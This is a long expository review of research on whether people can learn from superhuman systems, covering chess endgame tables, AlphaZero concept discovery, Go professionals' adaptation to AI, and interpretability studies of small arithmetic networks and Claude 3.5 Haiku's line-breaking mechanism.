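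A larger set of eight-piece tables went online in 2025. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because a game starts with eight such pairs and at least one usually survives. Players therefore see a small and unusual sample of the possible positions, and the ideas they learn from it may work poorly in the rest.

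Progress can be slow even in familiar endings. At a critical point in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black's only drawing move was to put the bishop in the corner. It took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the new endgame tables confirm it.

### Whether a usable rule exists

For people to use a rule for a chess ending, it has to be quick to apply as well as short. The rules of chess and the backward procedure together give a short description of every solved ending, because they determine every entry in its table, even when the table occupies terabytes. But a person cannot carry out the trillions of steps needed to work out those entries.

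The complete seven-piece set takes up 18.4 terabytes, only about a third of a bit per position. A table with no pattern could not be compressed this much, so the entries must be highly regular. Much of this regularity may be of little use to a player, however. Long runs of neighbouring positions with the same result compress well, but a player can't learn how to win from them.

Computer play looks strange partly because the computer is set to find the shortest win. In some positions with king and queen against king and rook, the queen can take the rook, which any beginner would understand, but a table that minimises the moves to mate gives a different move that mates one move sooner. A human method can waste moves like this as long as it keeps the win, though Browne used every move he had in his successful game. Allowing extra moves doesn't help much with a 584-move win, because 584 is the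 minimum against the best defence. A less precise method would take even longer, and the player would go hundreds of moves without a capture or promotion to show progress.

Some moves have short explanations that are very hard to find. In a position from a 2001 study by the composer Harold van der Heijden, White draws by moving the king to b4 but not to the adjacent square b5. The reason is a mutual zugzwang that can arise three moves later, a position where whichever side has to move is worse off. A good player can follow this once someone points it out. Computers have listed all such zugzwangs for endings with up to five pieces, and composers now search the lists for ideas.

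Nunn did this kind of work on a larger scale. He studied more than twenty of Thompson's tables and wrote three books about rook endings, minor-piece endings and endings without pawns. His work shows that people can study a source that contains no explanations and find recognisable defences and ways to break them. In 1995 he was confident that others would keep explaining endings in terms people could use.

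Tables also make it easy to test a proposed rule. A program can check it against every position and list all the exceptions, whereas Press and Golubev could only test their explanations of engine moves on a sample. Showing that no usable rule exists is much harder, because someone would have to exclude every rule up to a certain length, including rules built on concepts nobody has thought of yet. Nobody has found a usable rule for the longest wins. The history of queen against rook suggests that one might still be found, but the evidence is weak because the longest wins are almost twenty times as long as those in queen against rook.

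### Michie's human window

Michie thought programmers could address this problem. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), he treated making a program intelligible to its users as a separate goal from making its information more accurate or producing it with fewer resources. He asked that a person be able to both understand a procedure and carry it out.

Van Emden and Vellino illustrate the idea with the ending of queen against rook. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end is easy to understand, but nobody can do the search in their head, because short-term memory can hold only a few moves and replies. Anyone could use a printed copy of Thompson's table by looking up a position, as in a telephone directory, and playing the move beside it, but the table contains no reasons for the moves.

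Many other programs use more memory than a pure search and more calculation than a pure table. For example, a program can sort positions into classes by features that a player can see and recommend a move for each class, or it can divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and search only as far as the next goal. Michie used the term "human window" for the range in which people can both understand and carry out a procedure. He wanted researchers to find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, to put the machine's knowledge in a form that fits inside it.

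His concern went beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

Van Emden and Vellino are fairly optimistic that intelligible programs can also be efficient. They argue that the most efficient program for a task usually balances memory against calculation, and that concepts such as stages and goals are a good way to strike that balance. They concede that small endings don't require this balance, because even the cheapest computer can store the whole table, but full chess does because it has far too many positions to list. However, the best balance for a computer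 may be very different from the best balance for a brain, since a computer can search millions of positions while a person examines a few. Modern engines combine stored knowledge with search, and grandmasters still cannot explain many of the engines' moves.

### When machine-learned rules help people

Michie also proposed a strict standard for machine learning. An "ultra-strong" learner has to teach people what it has found, so that they do better than they would by studying the same examples alone. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested this with inductive logic programming, which learns from examples and writes its results as logical rules.

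Some of these systems invent intermediate concepts to shorten their rules. A program that learns about families might create one term that covers both mothers and fathers, but label it with an arbitrary symbol. In their first set of experiments, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's comprehension of a rule depended on its complexity and on whether it contained unnamed concepts like this.

Muggleton and colleagues then compared learning from examples with learning from the machine's rule. The concept had the same structure as "grandparent", but they presented it as a fact about invented chemical reactions so that participants could not rely on what they knew about families. Participants could not work out the concept from examples, but they could apply the machine's definition correctly. The researchers concluded that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy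 to understand once explained.

This fits Nunn's experience with the third-rank defence. But it is limited evidence of understanding, because a person could apply the definition to new examples without being able to adapt it or say why it holds.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai and colleagues asked whether a correct rule could also make people worse at a task. A program learned winning strategies for noughts and crosses, and the researchers tested people on a game with the same structure but a different appearance. Players claim territories on islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. Some participants learned with explanations based on the program's rules, while others learned on their own.

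People given explanations did significantly better than unaided learners when the rule was suitable for them, and significantly worse when it was not. Ai and colleagues define suitability with a "cognitive window", a more exact version of Michie's idea. The rule must come from a space of possible rules small enough for the learner to handle, because a rule from a larger space can do harm. Using the rule must also take less effort than solving the problem the way the learner would have without it. Otherwise, the rule brings no benefit.

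If a correct rule can hurt people's play in a variant of noughts and crosses, a program that compressed a tablebase into thousands of correct rules would probably not help anyone play the ending. Those rules might fall outside the window of what people can use. The size of that window may depend on how people learn. Ai and colleagues suggest curriculum learning, in which people start with simple concepts and build up to harder ones. This could help people master a rule that is too complex to absorb at once, but it would not help much with a rule that takes too long to apply.

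## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

An endgame tablebase needs no general ideas because it can list every position in the endgames it covers. Full chess has far too many positions to list, so a neural network that plays it has to rely on features that many positions share. Some of these features may be useful ideas that no human player has. If researchers could find them inside the network, people might learn them directly instead of guessing at them from the network's moves.

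Chris Olah calls this general approach "microscope AI". As Evan Hubinger described it in 2019, people would train a powerful model, use interpretability to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Much of the appeal for safety is that the model would never have to act in the world. But the approach only works if people can understand what they find, and Olah expected that to get harder again once systems passed human level.

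In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that human games seem to lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the likely result. A search program uses both to explore promising continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero played against itself in this way, and training adjusted the network's weights so that its probabilities better matched the search's choices and its estimates better matched the actual results. The improved network then made the next searches stronger.

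AlphaZero trained without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that the trained network's activations predict many of the concepts human players use. This is better evidence about constructed domains than the comparisons of vision and language models, because AlphaZero learned from nothing human-made except the rules. It suggests that at least some chess concepts are natural abstractions.

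The overlap between human and machine concepts has limits. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts instead, or they may use the familiar ones less because the network has nearly finished selecting a move.

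Schut and colleagues also concentrated on late layers. They fed AlphaZero's network thousands of positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, and counted how many independent ways the activations varied. In one late layer the count was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. Some of the difference might come from stranger positions in AlphaZero's games, although the same count for the raw positions was almost equal (730 and 728).

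### How to find a concept without a name

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of activations, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, which is high when the concept is present. The list v can also be seen as a direction in a space with one dimension per activation, or 16,384 dimensions for the layer mentioned above. The method assumes that the network encodes concepts in this simple way. Many known concepts fit this assumption, but the method would miss any that don't.

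Researchers can find the weights for a known concept, such as an open file, from labelled examples. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had labelled, so they used AlphaZero's own choices instead. They searched its games for positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Concepts that separate the two probably emerged late in training and are more likely to be complex.

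For each of these positions, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If the preferred line pursues some goal, such as gaining space, a concept tied to that goal should score higher along the preferred line than along the others. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest weights that meet this condition:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

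Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for an inferior line, and d is the number of activations. The condition needs a minimum gap between the two sides, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose a layer had only three activations, (4, 7, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) in the inferior one. Only the middle value differs, so the method would put all the weight there. Real lines differ in thousands of activations, but minimising the total pushes most weights to zero and leaves a fairly simple concept. The problem is also convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

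Some plans aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added inferior lines that branch off later in the plan. Each added line is another condition that v must satisfy, which makes v less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

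Once the researchers had a direction, they searched for other positions where the preferred and inferior lines satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions prototypes of the concept. A prototype and AlphaZero's solution together make a chess puzzle.

### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the directions this method finds are familiar concepts or apply to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples.

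The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. It already played chess, but it chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of the prototypes. Schut and colleagues trained it to match the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since learning from a stronger version might help a student regardless of the positions used.

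For the concepts Schut and colleagues report, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach. Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are good teaching material in general, and that part of the improvement has little to do with the particular concept.

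The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing a student. Many candidates may therefore have failed because even early versions of AlphaZero found the right moves, rather than because the concepts were too hard to teach.

The novelty filter then compared each remaining concept with human games. Schut and colleagues extracted two sets of basic directions from the network's activations, one from its responses to grandmasters' games and one from its responses to AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild the concept by combining k directions from each set, and calculated:

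novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both.

A concept is "novel" in this sense if it is poorly represented in grandmasters' games. Grandmasters may still know it, because players can avoid a familiar idea when its consequences are too hard to calculate during a game. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, and differ mainly in where it applies.

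### Four grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, which included the main line and a few variations. Finally, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. Schut and colleagues split the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which ones belonged to the same concept.

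| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players went from 25% correct to 47%.

One of the puzzles comes from the opening. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, which tempts Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. White has taken two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly weaker. This matters in a line where White gives up the queen, worth about nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and bishop worth six. After the sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn is on h6 but is losing if it is still on h7.

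In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed the move but, after seeing the solution, explained that it keeps a Black knight out, protects a pawn and supports the later sacrifice, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, and two of four new ones after studying the solutions.

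Both puzzles involve a modest move that improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual sacrifice, but that description would also fit many positions where the idea fails. Schut and colleagues compared the concept's direction with directions for known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing material. They say that the common idea isn't obvious and that their descriptions may not capture it fully.

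### How much the players learned

The sample is far too small to estimate how well grandmasters learn such concepts in general. One player accounted for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying the solutions had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

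Schut and colleagues report a stronger statistical result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so with this average and this split between concepts, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so the result is encouraging, but much less certain than the published figure implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

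The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts, such as a habit of looking for surprising moves after a dozen puzzles with surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues reply that elite players already look for non-obvious ideas routinely, which is true but doesn't rule out this possibility. Their experiment with student networks included a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The human experiment had no such group, so it can't show whether the players learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

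The Lichess post raises another doubt by suggesting that grandmasters may often notice the relevant idea but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, the solution depends on seeing the queen sacrifice and on one pawn's position, so a player who failed there may have lacked calculating ability rather than a concept. But a short session with a few solutions would hardly improve a world-class player's calculation, so if the gains are real, the players probably got better at choosing which moves to calculate. That improvement could be what learning the concept consists of, or it could again be a general willingness to consider odd moves.

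Players can also match AlphaZero's move without understanding it. To guard against lucky guesses, the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, counts a correct move with the wrong reasoning as a failure. So in positions they had not seen before, the players did more than match moves. But they had to justify only one move at a time, and nobody asked them to state the concept, say where it would stop working or use it in a different kind of position. The study provides decent evidence on one of the three tests of understanding, predicting new cases, and only a little on the other two.

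Even so, the players had a difficult task because they had only examples to learn from. Examples alone were not enough for the participants in the experiment by Muggleton and colleagues. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

### Concepts the filters removed

The study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the players saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to a network. If AlphaZero has concepts that are beyond people, the teachability filter probably removed many of them. It also removed concepts that were too easy or too specific, and the 97.6% figure doesn't separate these groups. The method also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction with few weights.

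A network is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. The student had the same design as its teacher and could go through the examples dozens of times, so it might learn patterns that a grandmaster could not. This could be why five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement, although chance could also explain that, since each test had only four puzzles. A person might also use knowledge from outside chess to learn something that the student missed. Teaching grandmasters a random sample of the rejected concepts would test how well the filter predicts what people can learn.

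If its modest gains hold up, the study shows that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has discovered for itself. It provides little evidence about whether there are other discoveries they cannot learn.

### Go professionals and superhuman programs

Evidence from the board game Go covers far more players over a much longer time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs became publicly available the next year. Professionals now study with them every day. The programs show recommended moves and estimated chances of winning, but not the reasons behind them.

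*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one the program KataGo would have chosen. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

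Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. After superhuman programs appeared, these new moves came earlier in the game. Before then, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The gap then shrank to about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

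The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused this, but *Computers and chess masters*, a review article, describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 the sequence is new in 99% of games. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the program's recommendations and a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

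These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against players having memorised local patterns. Go players know hundreds of standard exchanges for the corners of the board and can combine them into a position nobody has seen before.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the corner patterns formed by the first eight alternating moves in a corner across nearly 70,000 professional games. The pattern that became most popular had almost never occurred before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7%. Each year's four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, but their share then rose to as much as 37%. Players therefore moved away from historical patterns and played more like one another. They also spent less time on the corner patterns and more on later stages of the game, which is consistent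 with having prepared the patterns in advance.

The changes were largest among the strongest players. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, only very strong players can work out what the moves mean and how to continue. This is plausible and fits the choice of world-class grandmasters for the AlphaZero study. But top players may just spend more time with the programs, which would produce the same figures even if those players understood the moves no better than anyone else.

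A participant in the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) claims that players have improved only before move 60, when they can copy memorised moves, and not in the decisive later stages. Shin and colleagues cannot settle this because they examined only the first 60 moves. They chose that limit because earlier work suggested that players learn from AI mainly in the early part of the game. Their results for moves 21 to 50 still suggest that players can apply some of what they have learned to unfamiliar positions, though this could reflect something more limited than a general improvement in judgement.

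Two further reports seem to disagree about how much Go has changed, but they measure different things. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and finds that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves. Its analysis uses the first two moves, which could stay much the same while the eight-move corner patterns changed completely. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who copy the programs instead of developing their own style, and notes that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. This match rate is weak evidence of copying, because about 40% of the opening moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's choice.

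Go professionals made these gains without anyone examining a network's internals. To show that microscope AI adds something, a study would have to find that players who learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero improve more than equally strong players who spend the same time studying an engine's best moves. Schut and colleagues did not make that comparison.

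## Reverse-engineering networks trained on modular arithmetic

Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero's network that seem to correspond to chess ideas, but they did not work out how the network computes a move. Researchers have come closer to fully explaining much smaller networks trained on artificial tasks where every correct answer is known. In the best-known case, they worked out how a network had learned to add numbers using a method that isn't taught in schools.

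### Addition on a clock

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed success that researchers call "grokking".

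A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned the numbers into angles instead. The same method works on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, we add 270° and 150° to get 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

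cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines of 270° and 150° are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 2 is at 60° and scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

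With 113 hours on the clock, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer can score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network separates them better by using five circles at once. Counting from 0 to 112 and back to 0 goes around these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and these numbers are the network's "key frequencies". The number eight places away from the correct answer scores 0.998 on the first circle but does badly on two of the others. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5 because it is the only one that scores 1 on every circle.

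### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only a few frequencies were prominent. A formula using the five key frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

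The waves could still have been a side effect of some other method, so the researchers tested this by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on newer networks, in which a few waves were again sufficient and necessary for modular arithmetic.

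The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have performed at each stage of training using only the five key frequencies. That performance began to improve well before accuracy on new pairs did. The angle method had been forming since about the 1,400th pass. Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

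People can predict what will happen when they change this network, apply the explanation to a different question, and say why the method gives the right answer. But they had a big advantage because the method, though unfamiliar as a way to add, used mathematics people already had. The identities are in school textbooks, and Fourier analysis is about two centuries old. If the network had relied on mathematics that nobody had developed, the same waves might have been much harder to recognise.

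### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method, which they called the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge. They called the first method the clock.

A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Other answers have their own lines. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

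This method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause the same problem. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed for particular distances between the two numbers, as expected if it uses midpoints. With three circles it reached 91%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

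The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention they had fixed, which made multiplication harder. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had seen the circles but had no pizza formula for comparison might have taken 75% as reasonable support for the clock.

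In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock and found the pizza's pattern in the inputs to its neurons. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that both methods follow a single plan. In this plan, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the correct one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from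 0 to 90.

All these researchers agree that the network puts numbers on circles at a few frequencies and selects the answer where the waves peak together, but they disagree about how it gets from the points for two numbers to the numbers' sum. Removing frequencies doesn't settle this, because both methods need them. The disagreement is also partly about how much detail an explanation needs, since two programs can carry out the same plan with different instructions. Even so, researchers were still arguing about a central step nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse-engineered.

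### Three explanations of group composition

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and a network can learn to predict which one. Three teams studied small networks trained on this task and came to different conclusions.

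Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to groups in general. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Rotations also correspond to matrices, so adding angles is a special case of this multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and selects the answer that best matches the product. In their main network, two families of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the outputs. When they removed the part of the activations that corresponded to the product in the more important family, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that count as noise under this explanation did not hurt performance.

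In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design but found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in one very simple case. Instead, almost every neuron sorted rearrangements into classes called cosets. One class might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to fifth place. A neuron for that class receives one number from each of the two rearrangements, and these numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the class. With five objects and five places, 25 classes like this are enough to identify the answer.

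The neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative, which loses information about whether the two numbers cancelled out. The class explanation therefore predicts that neurons would do better if they treated negative and positive totals alike. Stander and colleagues made this change to the trained networks, and the loss fell even further, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect. They also proved that counting shared classes would produce output scores that correlate with those the matrix explanation predicts, so much of the evidence for matrices fits both explanations.

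Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found real patterns in individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network carries out the multiplication step, and the class explanation was compatible with many sets of weights that would not solve the task. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and that each neuron handles one pair of them. This explains both earlier patterns. It also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices more often than another, since a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

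To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. A good explanation should make the proof quicker and the proven minimum close to the true accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. Using the class explanation, they could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks. This is only weak evidence against the class explanation, because their program may have translated it badly. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half the networks. Their explanation failed for the rest, and when they looked inside those networks, they found that many worked differently.

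They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the class method, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention can therefore refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes the test has weaker support than it seems. Removing a part shows whether the network depends on it, but several explanations of what the part does may still fit the result. The most useful evidence in this dispute came from predictions on which the explanations differed, and from proofs that would fail if an explanation left too much out.

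*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the matrix-based method has been proven to give correct answers, but the evidence that networks use it is only empirical. Nobody can yet predict which families of matrices a particular network will learn. This matters because two networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different algorithms.

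### From small networks to language models

Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they had several advantages: they could test every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had long studied the task. Researchers who study language models rarely have any of these advantages. Some of the same mathematics reappears in those models, however. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that large language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a version of the clock algorithm.

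*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why circles might appear in models trained on addition. If a model has to write a long number in pieces of three digits, it must calculate each piece modulo 1,000, which is clock arithmetic again. When a number fits into one piece, several methods work, and which one the model learns depends on the details of training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition rather than clock arithmetic, even for things that go round in cycles.

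*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, is one of the most detailed studies of a commercial language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. Unlike a person, who can see the edge of the page, the model receives only a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

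Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a twisted curve. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie almost entirely within six dimensions. Attention heads, which are components of the model, rotate this curve so that it nearly lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The two match most closely when the count is slightly below the width, so a close match indicates that the edge is near. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads that respond at different distances together give a precise estimate. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

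When the researchers replaced the activations for the true count with the average for a different count, the model's decision changed as expected. They also used the mechanism to mislead the model with something like an optical illusion. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the start of the line and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Predicting a new kind of mistake is good evidence that they understood part of the mechanism.

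Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. On real text, the flat boundary between places with and without a line break scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens, and they give no overall figure for how much of the behaviour they explained. They failed at first because they didn't know which quantities to look for. An automated search gave them a starting point by finding features that they could then recognise as character counts. They expect the geometric approach to be harder for more complex concepts, and it would be harder still for a representation that nobody can name.

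Other work does give percentages, but for narrow behaviours. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits, or small sets of connections, that handle the concept of animacy in models with three to four billion weights. The researchers selected the smallest circuit they found that met a threshold, chosen in advance, of 85% "faithfulness", a measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's preference for one continuation over another. Meeting that threshold does not mean that they could explain 85% of what the circuit computes, let alone of what the whole model does.

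Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one with the higher score sometimes performed worse on new examples. In one set-up, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points in these cases.

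## Circuits and instruments designed by machines

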